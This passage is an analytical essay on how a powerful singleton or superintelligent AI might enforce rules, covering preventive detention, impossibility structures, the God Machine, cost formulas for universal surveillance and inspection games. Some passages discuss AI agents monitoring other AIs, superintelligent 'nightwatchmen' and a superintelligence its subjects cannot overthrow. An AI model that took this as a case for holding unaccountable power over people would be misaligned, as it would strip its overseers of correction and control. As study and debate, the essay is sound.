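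Human officers would often be too slow to stop an AI that might complete a violation in seconds. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) suggests that developers could build AI agents to police other AI agents, monitoring them in real time and stepping in when their behaviour crosses a set risk threshold. An AI enforcer could be as fast as the AIs it watches, but it would still have to classify what they do, and the paper points out that the opacity of many AI systems makes abnormal behaviour hard to define.

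### Removing the means

A singleton can avoid much of this guesswork by making a violation impossible for everyone. A lock on a door works even if nobody knows which passer-by is a thief. This approach avoids the base-rate problem because it doesn't require predicting who will offend.

Bostrom's examples come mostly from biology. Governments could let only a few closely monitored companies own DNA synthesis machines, which make DNA to order, and everybody else would buy DNA from those companies. Governments could also require licences for amateur experimenters and background checks for staff in some laboratories. A background check involves prediction, but a person it wrongly flags loses a job rather than their freedom. For the same reason, Bostrom suggests that authorities could bar people under weak suspicion from buying dangerous equipment instead of jailing them. If the detector in the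 example wrongly flagged 8.2 million people, few would ever notice that they couldn't buy a DNA synthesis machine.

Restrictions of this kind work badly today partly because a would-be attacker can look for a country with laxer rules, but no country would have laxer rules under a singleton.

Software can refuse dangerous requests in a similar way. Bot Mutiny describes new limits on what ChatGPT will explain about past mass attacks, including how the attackers obtained their weapons. The limits apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking, so OpenAI doesn't have to work out who is dangerous, but historians are refused along with future attackers. Some of the restricted details are available elsewhere online, so the limits are only a partial barrier.

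Blocking access to the means of attack works best when a weapon needs something rare. Nielsen estimates that the energy in a one-kilotonne nuclear explosion would cost only about $50,000 at the wholesale price of electricity. He quotes the weapons designer Ted Taylor as saying that a crude bomb that could knock down the World Trade Center would take about a dozen kilograms of plutonium oxide powder, some high explosives and a few things from a hardware store. Governments don't need to restrict the hardware-store items, because they control the distribution of the powder and there is no known easy way to make it.

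In Bostrom's world of easy nuclear weapons, there is no such bottleneck. The authorities could ban glass and confiscate batteries, but broken panes would lie around for years and people would hide what they had. He imagines the authorities would still end up relying on informants and police raids. Keeping the method secret would not work for long either. Szilard would have had to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, and he could hardly do that without telling them why. Even if they all kept quiet, someone else would eventually make the same discovery.

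A singleton also has to know which means to block. Ćirković proposes that researchers map possible technologies and the links between them, so that they could identify the catastrophic ones in advance and avoid developing them. He compares this to a car mechanic, who can repair an engine without knowing every detail of every part. The mechanic, however, works on a machine that somebody designed and that has broken down in the same ways before. Even so, a rough map could show which few ingredients or instruments many dangerous technologies have in common.

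A restriction burdens everyone who had a harmless use for the restricted item. A ban on DNA machines burdens every honest biologist a little, whereas a false alarm burdens one person at a time, perhaps severely. Restricting plutonium is usually worthwhile because few people have a harmless use for it, but restricting glass would usually do far more harm than good because almost everyone uses it.

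### Acts that look innocent until the end

The weapon builder behaves unusually for a month, which gives the singleton time to notice. If nuclear weapons were easy to make from glass, metal and a battery, someone could own the materials for years and assemble them in an afternoon. Until then, they would look exactly like a person mending a window. Similarly, an engineer at a power station may type thousands of ordinary commands before the one that wrecks the station.

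If the only suspicious step lasts ten seconds and the nearest enforcer is ten minutes away, even a perfect detector can only record the violation. The singleton could move the barrier closer to the act, such as by requiring a second engineer to approve certain commands. It could also forbid the earlier, innocent steps, but that would interfere with many people who were never going to do any harm.

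The freedom tag shows what people do and say, but even with better sensors it would not show what they intend to do with a battery they already own. Members of a group have to communicate to share a plan, which might reveal the plan to the singleton. A person who works out a recipe alone and tells nobody gives the singleton much less to observe.

### Distance

Interception also fails when a warning takes too long to arrive or the enforcers take too long to respond. On Earth, signals cross the planet in a fraction of a second, so avoiding delays mostly requires having enough police or drones in the right places. Delays become a far more serious problem if people settle other star systems.

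In *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018), Phil Torres argues that no government could keep order across interstellar distances, and compares this to calling the police about a robbery and waiting three weeks for them to come. One of the planets Torres mentions, Gliese 581 d, is 20.4 light-years away, so news of a violation there would take about 20 years to reach Earth. A ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would then need about 80 more, so the enforcers would arrive about a century after the violation began.

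Torres doesn't expect deterrence to prevent attacks. Human settlers could have perhaps billions of descendant species, so the victims of an attack might never find out who was responsible, and attackers who expect to stay anonymous have little reason to fear retaliation. In a related article quoted by Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), Torres concluded that every second of delay in colonizing space is "immensely desirable".

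Ćirković (2018), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calls this picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive", and fears that people will take such arguments too seriously and give up a flourishing future in space. *Space settlement and the time of perils* adds that the distances that keep the police away would also make war difficult and very likely pointless. That is a fair reply if the danger is conquest, but a much weaker one if the attacker wants only to destroy. It doesn't address false vacuum decay, which would reach the neighbouring stars at the same moment as the first light from the disaster.

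Forethought concludes that the enforcer must already be present when someone attempts a violation. Its proposal develops a remark in a supplement to AI 2040, a plan to delay superintelligent AI until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Every probe that leaves the solar system would carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman", more powerful than anything else in the colony. It would monitor heavy industry and computer use, block attempts to build weapons that could endanger other star systems, and stop new probes from leaving without their own nightwatchman. It could tolerate some evasion in lesser matters, such as tax collection.

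This removes the delay in responding to a violation, but not the delay in learning about new kinds. Forethought wants anyone who discovers a new way to destroy the universe to share it with all the nightwatchmen, so that they can watch for it. A warning from Earth would still take 20 years to reach Gliese 581 d, and somebody there might make the same discovery in the meantime. Nobody on Earth could quickly repair a faulty nightwatchman either. A single bug could affect every colony at once if all the nightwatchmen had the same design, but giving each a different design would raise the chance that at least one had a dangerous flaw, which might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

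## Is it permissible to stop people before they act?

Even a perfect system of interception would use force on people who had not yet done the harm it is meant to stop. Whether that is wrong depends a good deal on what the enforcers do, because "prevention" covers three different things. In the running example, the singleton could lock the builder up because her profile suggests that she will make a weapon. It could wait until she has collected the parts and enter her workshop the day before assembly. Or it could design machine tools that cannot cut the critical shape for anyone. Detention relies on a prediction about the builder, interruption relies on evidence of what she is already doing, and restricting the tools requires no information about her.

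### Detaining someone on a prediction

The main objection to preventive detention is that a responsible adult can still decide not to commit the crime. Locking her up treats her like a natural hazard, and she loses her freedom as a convict does, even though she has done nothing.

The legal scholars Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner weigh this objection in *Preventive Justice* (2014). In a passage that Beyleveld and Brownsword quote in *Punitive and preventive justice in an era of profiling, smart prediction* (2019), they write that the state must keep its citizens safe and must also treat them as responsible moral agents. These duties conflict because preventing harm may mean acting before there is even reasonable suspicion, or against innocent people. Ashworth and Zedner would allow coercion only as a last resort, but they observe that governments usually settle the conflict in favour of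 prevention.

Supporters of detention can point to quarantine. If a state may confine someone who carries a deadly disease through no fault of her own, it seems odd that it may not confine someone who is very likely to kill on purpose. The US Supreme Court reasoned along similar lines in *United States v. Salerno* (1987), when it upheld a law that let judges hold dangerous defendants in jail before trial. The majority classed this as regulation rather than punishment. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected that, on that reasoning, Congress could impose a night-time curfew on all unemployed people if it found that they committed much of the violent crime and that much of it happened at night. But the majority read the law more narrowly, as requiring clear and convincing evidence that a particular defendant was a threat.

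Beyleveld and Brownsword think the comparison with quarantine fails because nobody thinks worse of a person for carrying a disease. When officials detain someone as a future killer, they make a moral judgement about her, based on her profile instead of evidence of a crime. A singleton could bring the detention closer to quarantine by making it comfortable and paying her for her time, but it would still be making that judgement.

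They propose three principles for measures aimed at particular people or groups. In plain words:

1. The state should restrict someone only if the evidence shows beyond all reasonable doubt that she would otherwise commit a crime.
2. The restriction should be necessary and proportionate.
3. The person should be able to demand the state's reasons and challenge them.

The crimes Beyleveld and Brownsword have in mind are attacks on what anyone needs in order to act at all, such as life and physical safety. Here they follow the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who argued that every agent must claim these things for herself and so, to be consistent, must respect other people's claim to them. They acknowledge that sceptics dispute the steps of Gewirth's argument, but someone could accept Beyleveld and Brownsword's principles without it.

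The first principle sets a very high standard, and they accept that predictive algorithms may not yet meet it. In the previous section's example, only about half the people still on the list after a human review were plotters, and no court would convict on those odds. But the principle doesn't take into account how much harm a suspect might do. If there is an even chance that a suspect will destroy a city, waiting for proof beyond reasonable doubt puts many lives at risk, and many people would want the standard of proof to fall as the possible harm rises.

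A singleton can reduce its need to detain people on predictions by watching suspects more closely and keeping enforcers nearby. The better its surveillance and the faster its response, the longer it can wait, and the more evidence it will have when it acts. Such detention is therefore hardest to justify for the most capable enforcers, except where the final step of the violation takes only seconds.

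Mistakes are also harder to discover when people are detained before they act. A wrongful conviction can come to light if the real culprit confesses, but a person detained on a prediction commits no crime whether or not the prediction was right. Beyleveld and Brownsword reply that courts don't have direct access to the truth either, and that both kinds of decision rest on evidence that officials can review. That is true, but a singleton that detained everyone it flagged would find it very hard to learn how often it was wrong.

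Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the use of AI to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment rests solely on profiling or personality traits. The word "solely" means that assessments combining profiling with other evidence may be allowed. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. Forecasts of where crime will happen generally fall outside the ban, because it concerns predictions about individuals. Under a rule like this, a singleton could investigate the builder for buying suspicious parts, but could not use AI to single her out based only on her age, her temperament and the books she reads.

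### Interrupting an attempt

Entering the workshop the day before assembly is much easier to justify. By then the builder has acted on her choice, and the evidence against her is what she has done. Farrell's principle of self-defence allows people to harm someone whose deliberate wrongdoing would otherwise harm them, and the builder loses only a set of parts that she had no right to assemble.

If the singleton forbids ever earlier steps, however, interrupting people gradually becomes detaining them on a prediction. Governments already treat many preparations for terrorism as serious crimes, which allows the police to arrest people before an attack. Beyleveld and Brownsword object to criminalising harmless acts merely because the people who do them are more likely to commit crimes later. If a part has no use except in the weapon, a singleton can reasonably treat buying it as the start of an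 attempt. But if plumbers also use the part, a ban on buying it would punish people for resembling weapon builders.

Reliable prevention also makes an attempt weaker evidence of bad intent. Rich (2013), in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, points out that people who know that a machine will block anything illegal can stop being careful. An engineer who is unsure whether a design is lawful can send it to the machine tool and see whether it is blocked. An observer who saw only the attempt could not distinguish her from someone who hoped to build a weapon. This evidence becomes weaker as people rely more on a singleton's barriers, so a singleton that punishes attempts would need other evidence of her intent before punishing her.

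### Making an act impossible for everyone

Rich, an American law professor, uses the term "impossibility structures" for government measures that aim to make a crime practically impossible. One example would be a system that makes every car brake automatically at a red light, whereas a traffic camera deters drivers by catching those who run the light. The braking system applies to all drivers, so nobody has to decide which of them are dangerous.

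This equal treatment is a moral advantage. Rich notes that police and prosecutors choose whom to stop and charge, and that prejudice can affect their choices. They also stop many innocent people. If nobody can commit the crime, there is no victim, no investigation and no prisoner whose family has to manage alone. Beyleveld and Brownsword's demand for proof about the individual also seems not to apply here, because restricting everyone does not involve accusing anyone.

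People may still hate being prevented from breaking a law. In the 1970s, American regulators briefly required that new cars not start until the driver had fastened a seatbelt, and the public outcry led Congress to forbid such a requirement. Rich thinks that people accept some laws only because they expect patchy enforcement. Other laws are too broad. A speed limit also applies to drivers who could safely go faster, and a car that could not exceed the limit would hold them to it all the time.

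Rich's main test case is a device, then under development, that would measure a driver's blood alcohol from breath or skin and stop a drunk driver from using the car. Accidents involving drunk drivers killed more than 10,000 people in the United States in 2009, so the benefits could be very large. But the device would stop some sober drivers by mistake, and insurers or the police might want its data for other purposes. Emergencies are harder to deal with, since a man who is over the limit may be the only person who can drive his wife to hospital to give birth. An override button would help him, but drunk people are poor judges of what counts as an emergency.

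Drunk driving is unusually easy to block because the law defines it by a measurement. Elon University's *Michael Rich publishes op-ed in The New York Times* quotes a newspaper article in which Rich wrote that perfect prevention is permissible for strict-liability crimes, where guilt doesn't depend on what the offender was thinking. For most other offences, he wrote, it threatens "our right to be free in our thoughts".

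That objection is powerful against drugs or devices that change what people want. It doesn't apply to a lock, which stops a thief without anyone needing to know what she is thinking. But a lock also stops people with good intentions. A singleton could likewise prevent the weapon builder's machine tool from cutting a particular shape without invading anyone's mind, but it would have to accept that nobody could cut that shape for a harmless purpose either.

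Punishing offenders also teaches people that the act was wrong, whereas a barrier only stops it. Beyleveld and Brownsword borrow an example from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who imagines an Athens whose laws work so smoothly that citizens almost never do wrong, hardly notice the laws, and can't explain why their behaviour is good. This would be sad, but it would take a great many barriers to produce it. People who can't build city-destroying weapons still have plenty of chances to lie, cheat and be cruel, and to learn from the results. Rich suggests that a barrier may even strengthen moral norms, because people come to see the act as something one doesn't do.

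Beyleveld and Brownsword conclude that a community doesn't have to treat such barriers as a last resort. They ask that the barriers fit the community's values and that people continue to understand the reasons for them. If there is reasonable doubt that a barrier protects anything important, they would generally use rules that people can still break for reasons of conscience instead.

Bostrom's "subtle enforcer" would have difficulty meeting these conditions. Rich warns that people may not realise their government has removed an option, so they don't know to complain. If a singleton secretly spoiled forbidden weapons, its subjects would be unable to discuss whether it should.

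### The God Machine

A barrier that could read intentions would be much more selective than a lock. In 2012 the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson imagined one, a computer called the God Machine that monitors everyone's mental states and can alter them within nanoseconds without anybody noticing. Persson and Savulescu (2016) explain in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* that it intervenes only when someone is about to decide, or has just decided, to do something as bad as murder, torture or rape. It then makes the person change their mind or forget the idea. It ignores petty theft because Persson and Savulescu think interfering with freedom is bad in itself and can be justified only by preventing a greater harm.

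They argue that this would take away very little freedom, using a thought experiment based on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's work. Suppose a mechanism in your brain would force you to make the right decision if you were about to make a wrong one. You consider the reasons and make the right decision unaided, so the mechanism never switches on. You seem to deserve as much credit as someone without the mechanism, because you decided in the same way and for the same reasons. The God Machine would likewise not interfere with anyone who never decides to commit a terrible crime.

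The would-be murderer does lose an option, but it is one the law already forbids. As quoted in the review *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, Savulescu and Persson write, "What we weren't free to do, the God Machine makes strictly impossible." They think that even if people lose something, the absence of victims outweighs the loss.

Their most persistent critic is the philosopher John Harris. Harris (2010) argued in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* that the reliable ways to make people morally better are old ones, such as education and good parenting, along with general improvements in their ability to think. He also holds that virtue requires the "freedom to fall", meaning the freedom to do wrong. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* notes that he connects this freedom with both autonomy and virtue but is often inconsistent about why it matters.

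Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, replied that people can lose a freedom without ever trying to use it. If officials secretly cancel your passport, you have lost something even if you never travel. Similarly, suppose a seriously ill woman keeps a lethal dose of painkillers in case her life becomes unbearable, and the God Machine replaces them with sugar pills. Even if she dies naturally without reaching for them, the machine has taken away her power to decide when to die.

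Harris is right that losing an unused option can be a loss of freedom. Persson and Savulescu can also be right that someone who never tries to use the option acts freely, because having an option is different from acting freely. Harris's examples are persuasive partly because the options in them are worth having. It is much harder to see what a person loses when she can no longer torture a child. Persson and Savulescu quote Ivan Karamazov, in Dostoevsky's novel, who asks why anyone should know good and evil "when it costs so much".

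The argument from virtue faces a similar difficulty. Under the God Machine, people could still commit smaller wrongs, such as stealing or evading tax, and could still be good by choosing not to. But *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* raises a subtler problem about praise. Since the machine works unnoticed, if a man spared his enemy, neither he nor anyone else could be sure the decision was his own. A machine that told people whenever it intervened would largely avoid this problem.

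Harris also doubts that anyone could trust such a machine. It would have to think for itself to tell grave wrongs from lesser ones, and it might reach a monstrous conclusion. He imagines it deciding that the eye leads people into temptation and arranging for all future children to be born blind. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review the machine's rules. But they would permanently list some acts as forbidden and others as permitted, and the machine would change the minds of any members about to vote against these lists, so nobody could correct a mistake in them.

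A singleton could get most of the God Machine's benefits without altering anyone's mind. If it takes away the builder's parts, she keeps her plan, her anger and her opinion of the singleton, and she can defend them in public. This doesn't improve her character, but the singleton's purpose is to protect the city. Altering minds would be necessary only where a crime could happen too fast for any outside barrier to stop it, as with a bomb that one person can assemble in seconds from household objects.

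### Whether punishment leaves people freer

Even if the God Machine never intervened, it might make people less free. Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry?* (2013), relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that freedom means not being under anyone's domination. A slave with a kind master might be able to do whatever he likes, but he is still unfree because the master could stop him at any time. The God Machine could control any decision, so Sparrow concludes that it dominates everyone, including people it never interferes with.

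This objection applies equally to an AI singleton that only punishes, because it could decide tomorrow to punish something else. Sparrow later extended the argument to any friendly superintelligent AI. Luck (2024) reports in *Freedom, AI and God* that Sparrow thinks citizens ultimately control a government through their ability to overthrow it, and that they could not overthrow a superintelligence. By Bostrom's definition, a singleton can defeat threats to its supremacy, so one that its subjects don't control would dominate them however it enforced its rules. A democratic world republic might escape the objection if voters could replace its leaders. Luck points out that Sparrow's reasoning would also give people a reason to hope that a perfectly good God does not exist. Many people would find that hard to accept, but this doesn't prove the reasoning wrong.

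The threat of punishment removes options even though it leaves people able to break the rules, so the freedom to fall favours punishment less than it might seem to. Once the singleton announces its sanction, and if detection is nearly certain, the builder can no longer make her weapon and go home. If she makes it, she will go to prison or, under Alexander's satellite, die. If she holds back out of fear, she shows no more virtue than someone a machine has blocked.

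A threat may be worse for virtue than a barrier in one respect. A decent person under the God Machine refrains from murder for the same reasons she always had, whereas a threat gives her a selfish reason as well. Beyleveld and Brownsword worry that selfish reasons can crowd out moral ones. They cite the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, who studied Israeli day-care centres that began fining parents for collecting their children late. More parents then came late, perhaps because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for.

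Punishment can also take away far more freedom than prevention does. Twenty years in prison removes nearly all of the builder's choices, while confiscation removes one. If she succeeds, her victims also lose all of their choices.

Punishment does preserve the chance to break a rule when breaking it is right. Rich mentions a driver who speeds to get an injured person to hospital and a ship's captain who enters a forbidden port in a storm. If violations are only punished, both can act first and explain themselves to a court afterwards. A barrier can let them through only if it has an exception, which other people will try to abuse. Freedom is therefore a strong reason to prefer punishment for rules that are sometimes mistaken or too broad, but a very weak one for a ban on weapons that could destroy a city, unless the singleton is itself so dangerous that someone might be right to build such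 a weapon.

The value of this freedom also depends on how severe the sanction is. A father driving his injured daughter to hospital will gladly pay a small fine for speeding, but he may hesitate to speed if the satellite will kill him for it and nobody can call it off. When sanctions are light, people with a good enough reason can still choose to break a rule. A sanction severe enough to deter someone who badly wants to destroy a city would leave hardly anyone that choice.

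## Comparing the costs of punishment and prevention in one model

Moral objections rule out some methods of enforcement, but a singleton could still permissibly enforce most rules in several ways. Economists choose between such methods by comparing what each costs with the harm it fails to prevent.

### Before the act, after the act or after the harm

*The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell, 1993) classified methods of enforcement by the type of sanction, who takes action and when. Shavell set out the theory again in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003). The law can prevent an act, as a fence around a reservoir stops people from polluting it. It can punish the act whether or not harm follows, as when a city fines a hotel for having no sprinklers. Or it can make the person responsible pay only after someone suffers harm, as courts do after car accidents.

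In the running example, the singleton could take the builder's parts, imprison her for building the weapon, or imprison her only if she uses it. Shavell judges each method by the benefits people get from their acts, minus the harm those acts do and the cost of enforcement.

The choice depends partly on who knows more about the danger. If someone leaves a live wire exposed and the state has no idea how likely anyone is to step on it, the state can't set a sensible fine for exposing it. An injury would be evidence of how dangerous the wire was, so the state has a reason to wait and penalize only if someone is hurt. If the state knows that an insecticide causes cancer and farmers don't, it has a reason to act early, because farmers who expect no harm won't fear a penalty for causing it.

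A powerful AI would probably know more than its subjects about which pathogens and machines are dangerous, which favours early intervention. Shavell notes that a state with better information could instead warn people and rely on the threat of sanctions to deter them. That would work for an insecticide, but it would be dangerous for a weapon that anyone could make at home, because the apocalyptic residual (the few people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves) would learn from the warning what to make.

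The AI's advantage shrinks when the danger depends on what a person intends. Shavell suggests that if the state can't tell which gun carriers will threaten somebody, it may do better to punish brandishing a gun than to ban carrying one. Similarly, the buyer of a metal part knows whether she wants it for a pump or a weapon, but the singleton may not.

Sanctions also have to be large enough and likely enough to deter. Shavell imagines an act that brings someone a benefit of 50 and has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, so the act does more harm than good. If the state punishes only when harm occurs, it can take at most everything the person owns, and only one time in ten. This threat deters only people with assets of at least 500, because 10 per cent of 500 is 50. If the state instead always imposes a sanction of 100 for the act itself, assets of 50 are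 enough.

Shavell's example assumes that the state always catches the person. If it catches her with probability q, and the act causes harm with probability w, the assets needed to deter someone who gains b are

- b/q if the state punishes the act
- b/(qw) if it punishes only the harm

With Shavell's figures, raising q from 1 per cent to 99 per cent lowers the first threshold from 5,000 to about 51, and the second from 50,000 to about 505. Better detection helps both methods, but punishing harm still requires ten times the assets. The difference is far larger for rare disasters. Suppose a laboratory saves $1,000 by skipping a precaution, creating a one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic. Even if detection is certain, the laboratory would need assets of $1 billion for a penalty for the pandemic to deter it, but only $1,000 for a penalty for skipping the precaution to do so.

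Shavell favours prevention where polluters are hard to catch, or where a firm could do far more damage than it could pay for. A singleton would catch nearly all violators, so it would have less reason to prevent acts and more reason to punish them, provided it punished dangerous acts without waiting for a disaster. But some people and firms would still have too little to lose for punishment to deter them.

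Administrative cost can favour either punishment or prevention. A fence around a reservoir may be much cheaper than police who patrol the shore and catch polluters. But to prevent bad driving, the state would have to put a police officer in every car, which Shavell called "absurdly expensive" in 2003. Software in the car could now do much of the officer's job. Waiting for harm keeps the number of cases down, because dangerous behaviour usually harms nobody. Shavell thinks courts might face at least a thousand times as many cases if they had to judge every careless act instead of only those that cause accidents. An AI could judge them cheaply, but people would still have to spend time answering the accusations.

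Fines have another advantage, which Shavell describes in contract law. If keeping a contract would ruin someone, they can break it and pay damages instead, so the sanction works as an "escape hatch". A small speeding fine does the same for a father driving his injured daughter to hospital.

### When would it pay to watch everyone?

Shavell describes much of his discussion as conjectural, and he does not estimate how dangerous violators must be before prevention is worth its cost. A rough calculation shows what the answer depends on. Suppose that a singleton already punishes violations reliably, and is considering whether to watch everybody as well, in order to stop the people whom punishment does not deter. Universal prevention pays when

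u × h × V > m + a × f

The left side is the yearly benefit per person, where u is the share of the population that attempts an undeterred violation each year, h is the number of deaths each violation would cause, and V is the value of preventing one death. On the right side, m is the yearly cost of surveillance per person, a is the number of false alarms per person per year, and f is the cost of each false alarm.

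Let u be one in a million and V be $10 million, which is close to the figure American regulators use. Let m be $140, Bostrom's estimate for his High-tech Panopticon. Suppose that one person in 10,000 suffers a false alarm each year and that each false alarm costs $100,000, perhaps because it leads to weeks of detention. The right side is then $140 + $10 = $150. The left side is $10 times the average number of people a violator would kill, so universal prevention pays if that number is more than 15.

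In a population of 8.2 billion, the singleton would raise 820,000 false alarms a year, which would cost $82 billion on top of the cost of surveillance. In exchange, it would stop 8,200 violators who would have killed 123,000 people.

The threshold moves a great deal when the assumptions change:

| Change from the first calculation | Yearly cost per person | Deaths per violator at which it pays |
|---|---|---|
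| None | $150 | 15 |
| One violator in 10 million people | $150 | 150 |
| One violator in a billion people | $150 | 15,000 |
| Surveillance costs $14 | $24 | 2.4 |
| One person in 100 suffers a false alarm | $1,140 | 114 |
| Each person would pay $1,000 a year not to be watched | $1,150 | 115 |

The number of violators is the hardest input to estimate. Bostrom guesses that more than one person in a million has the motive to destroy civilization, but most of them might never try. Cheaper measures would also leave fewer violators for surveillance to stop. If restrictions on a few rare ingredients stopped nine violators in ten, surveillance could stop only the tenth, so the threshold would rise from 15 deaths to 150.

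On the other hand, $140 may overstate the extra cost of prevention, because a singleton also needs some surveillance to punish people reliably. If it would spend $100 of that anyway to catch violators afterwards, prevention adds $50, including false alarms, and the threshold falls to five deaths.

For a weapon that kills a million people, prevention is still worth its cost under almost any of these changes. With the original costs, stopping one such attack every eight years would justify the cost of the whole system. But the same calculation can support watching everyone to stop ordinary murders. If each violator kills one person, prevention is worth its cost once more than 15 people in a million commit a murder each year, a rate that many countries exceed today. Few people would accept a camera around their neck for that reason, which suggests that the formula leaves out something they care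 about.

The most obvious omission is liberty. The table's last row puts a price on it, but many people would deny that a sum of money can represent what they lose by being watched all the time. Abuse is also missing. Suppose the system adds a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone seizes it and rules as a tyrant, and that each person would count this as a $1 million loss. That adds $1,000 per person to the yearly cost and raises the threshold to 115 deaths. If the chance is 1 in 100, the threshold rises to 1,015. Nobody knows which chance is closer to the truth, and the difference between them matters more than anything in Bostrom's budget.

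The formula also assumes that prevention always works, and it includes only people alive now. If a system stopped only half of the violators, each would have to be twice as dangerous for prevention to be justified. Including future generations would greatly increase the value of preventing extinction, but also the harm of a permanent tyranny.

### The inspection game

A singleton could spend much less by checking only some people some of the time. Subjects would then adjust their behaviour to how often it checks, and it would adjust its checks to their behaviour. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, point out that Becker's model omits this mutual adjustment because it treats the chance of being caught as fixed. The political scientist George Tsebelis argued in 1989 that when the adjustment is included, heavier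 punishment no longer affects crime.

Tsebelis's argument uses what game theorists call an inspection game. Suppose that a violation is worth 10 to a subject and that the sanction is 20. An inspection costs the singleton 1. A violation does 10 units of damage, but if an inspector is there the singleton can undo half of it. In each cell, the subject's payoff comes first and the singleton's second:

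| | Subject obeys | Subject violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Singleton inspects** | 0, −1 | −10, −6 |
| **Singleton doesn't inspect** | 0, 0 | 10, −10 |

If both sides choose at the same time, no pair of definite choices is stable. If the subject is certain to obey, the singleton saves money by not inspecting. But if it is certain not to inspect, she violates, which gives it a reason to inspect, and inspection gives her a reason to obey. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random, each with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between their two options.

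Let p be the probability of inspection. A subject who violates gets 10 − 20p on average, and one who obeys gets 0, so she is indifferent when p is a half. In general, with a gain of b and a sanction of s,

p = b/s

Let v be the probability of a violation. The singleton gets −1 − 5v on average if it inspects and −10v if it doesn't. These are equal when v is one-fifth. In general, if an inspection costs k and undoes r units of damage when it finds a violation,

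v = k/r

The sanction does not appear in the second formula. If the singleton doubles the sanction to 40, the rate of inspection falls from a half to a quarter, and subjects still violate a fifth of the time. A heavier sanction would discourage violations if inspections stayed the same, but the singleton would then have less reason to inspect and would cut inspections until violating was worthwhile again.

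Lowering the cost of inspection does reduce violations in this game. If an inspection cost 0.01 instead of 1, the violation rate would fall from 20 per cent to 0.2 per cent. So Tsebelis's result matters little for a singleton that can check on people at almost no cost, even if it decides afresh each time whether to look.

People do not behave quite as the equilibrium predicts. Rauhut and Junker had 196 people play a version of the game over 30 rounds, in which some could steal money from each other and others could pay to inspect them. Stealing brought 5 points, and the penalty for being caught was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the other half. The heavier penalty reduced both inspections and theft, whereas in theory it should have cut inspections from 83 per cent to 20 per cent and left theft at 50 per cent. In the experiment that began with the light penalty, theft was typically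 between 54 and 66 per cent under that penalty and between 33 and 46 per cent under the heavy one.

Rauhut and Junker then simulated players whose decisions mixed calculation with random noise. The simulation matched the results well when noise made up about half of each decision. They conclude that punishment deters people because people do not reason as thoroughly as game theory assumes. If they are right, AI subjects that reason more thoroughly than people might respond less to heavier punishment, unless the enforcer fixes its inspection rate in advance.

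### Committing to a rate of inspection

In 1966 the mathematician Michael Maschler considered an inspector who announces a rate of inspection and is bound by it. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends his result, known as inspector leadership. If the singleton in the example commits to inspecting 51 per cent of the time, a violation gives the subject 10 − (0.51 × 20) = −0.2, so she obeys. The singleton then loses only 0.51, from the inspections, compared with 2 in the simultaneous game.

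In general, any inspection rate above b/s stops the violation. At exactly b/s the subject is indifferent, but von Stengel shows that she still obeys in equilibrium. If she didn't, the singleton could make her obey by raising the rate slightly. Heavier sanctions are useful again under commitment because they let the singleton inspect less without increasing violations. A sanction of 40 halves the rate it needs.

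The commitment to inspect is hard to keep for the same reason that threats of punishment are hard to carry out. Once everybody obeys, inspections find nothing, and the singleton would do better to skip them. Maschler imagined using a roulette wheel to decide when to inspect, so that others could verify the odds. A long-lived enforcer may not need the wheel, since Andreozzi (2010), in *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, found that a forward-looking inspector facing a population of short-sighted potential criminals does as well as one who can commit.

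Subjects also have to know the inspection rate. *Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026) reports an experiment with 675 people in which one player in each group could take 1,500 points intended for the German Red Cross. That player knew the sanction but not the chance of being caught. When somebody had deliberately chosen the sanction, enforcers tended to combine higher sanctions with more monitoring. Potential takers did not expect this, and on average they estimated the same chance of detection whatever the sanction. A singleton that wanted people to believe that inspections were frequent would therefore have to publish the rate, because a harsh penalty would not convey it.

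The inspector's preferences matter as much as its ability to commit. Maschler's result requires an inspector who prefers obedience to catching a violation. Suppose that a police force earns 5 for each violator it catches, pays 1 for each inspection and doesn't care about the damage. If it commits to inspecting slightly less than half the time, everyone violates and it makes a profit of nearly 2 per subject. If it commits to inspecting slightly more than half the time, everyone obeys and it loses about 0.5 per subject. Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding policemen increases crime*, likewise found that stronger incentives to enforce the law can increase violations when the inspector moves first. Designers of an AI enforcer should therefore reward it for low violation rates and not for arrests.

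Delegating monitoring creates a related problem. Buechel and Muehlheusser (2016), in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats*, study an authority that leaves monitoring to an agent and sees only how many offenders the agent catches. Few arrests could mean that strict monitoring deters offenders or that the agent hardly looks. They find that heavier punishment can weaken deterrence because it reduces how much monitoring the authority can get the agent to do. An AI that ran its own sensors would avoid this problem, unlike a world republic with a large police force.

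A fixed budget of inspections is also risky. In von Stengel's full model, the inspector has a limited number of visits to spread over a longer period, and the subject can count them. The subject might, for example, be stealing nuclear material in small amounts until she has enough for a bomb. If the inspector commits to a random schedule, the subject obeys while any visits remain and violates at every opportunity once they run out. A singleton could avoid this by deciding at random each day whether to inspect, regardless of past inspections.

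Mistakes raise the inspection rate that the singleton needs. If it wrongly clears 5 per cent of the guilty people it inspects and wrongly convicts 5 per cent of the innocent ones, it has to inspect about 56 per cent of the time instead of 50. Avenhaus and Okada (1992) found in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* that announcing the inspection procedure in advance can still lead subjects to obey when false alarms are possible, under what they call reasonable assumptions.

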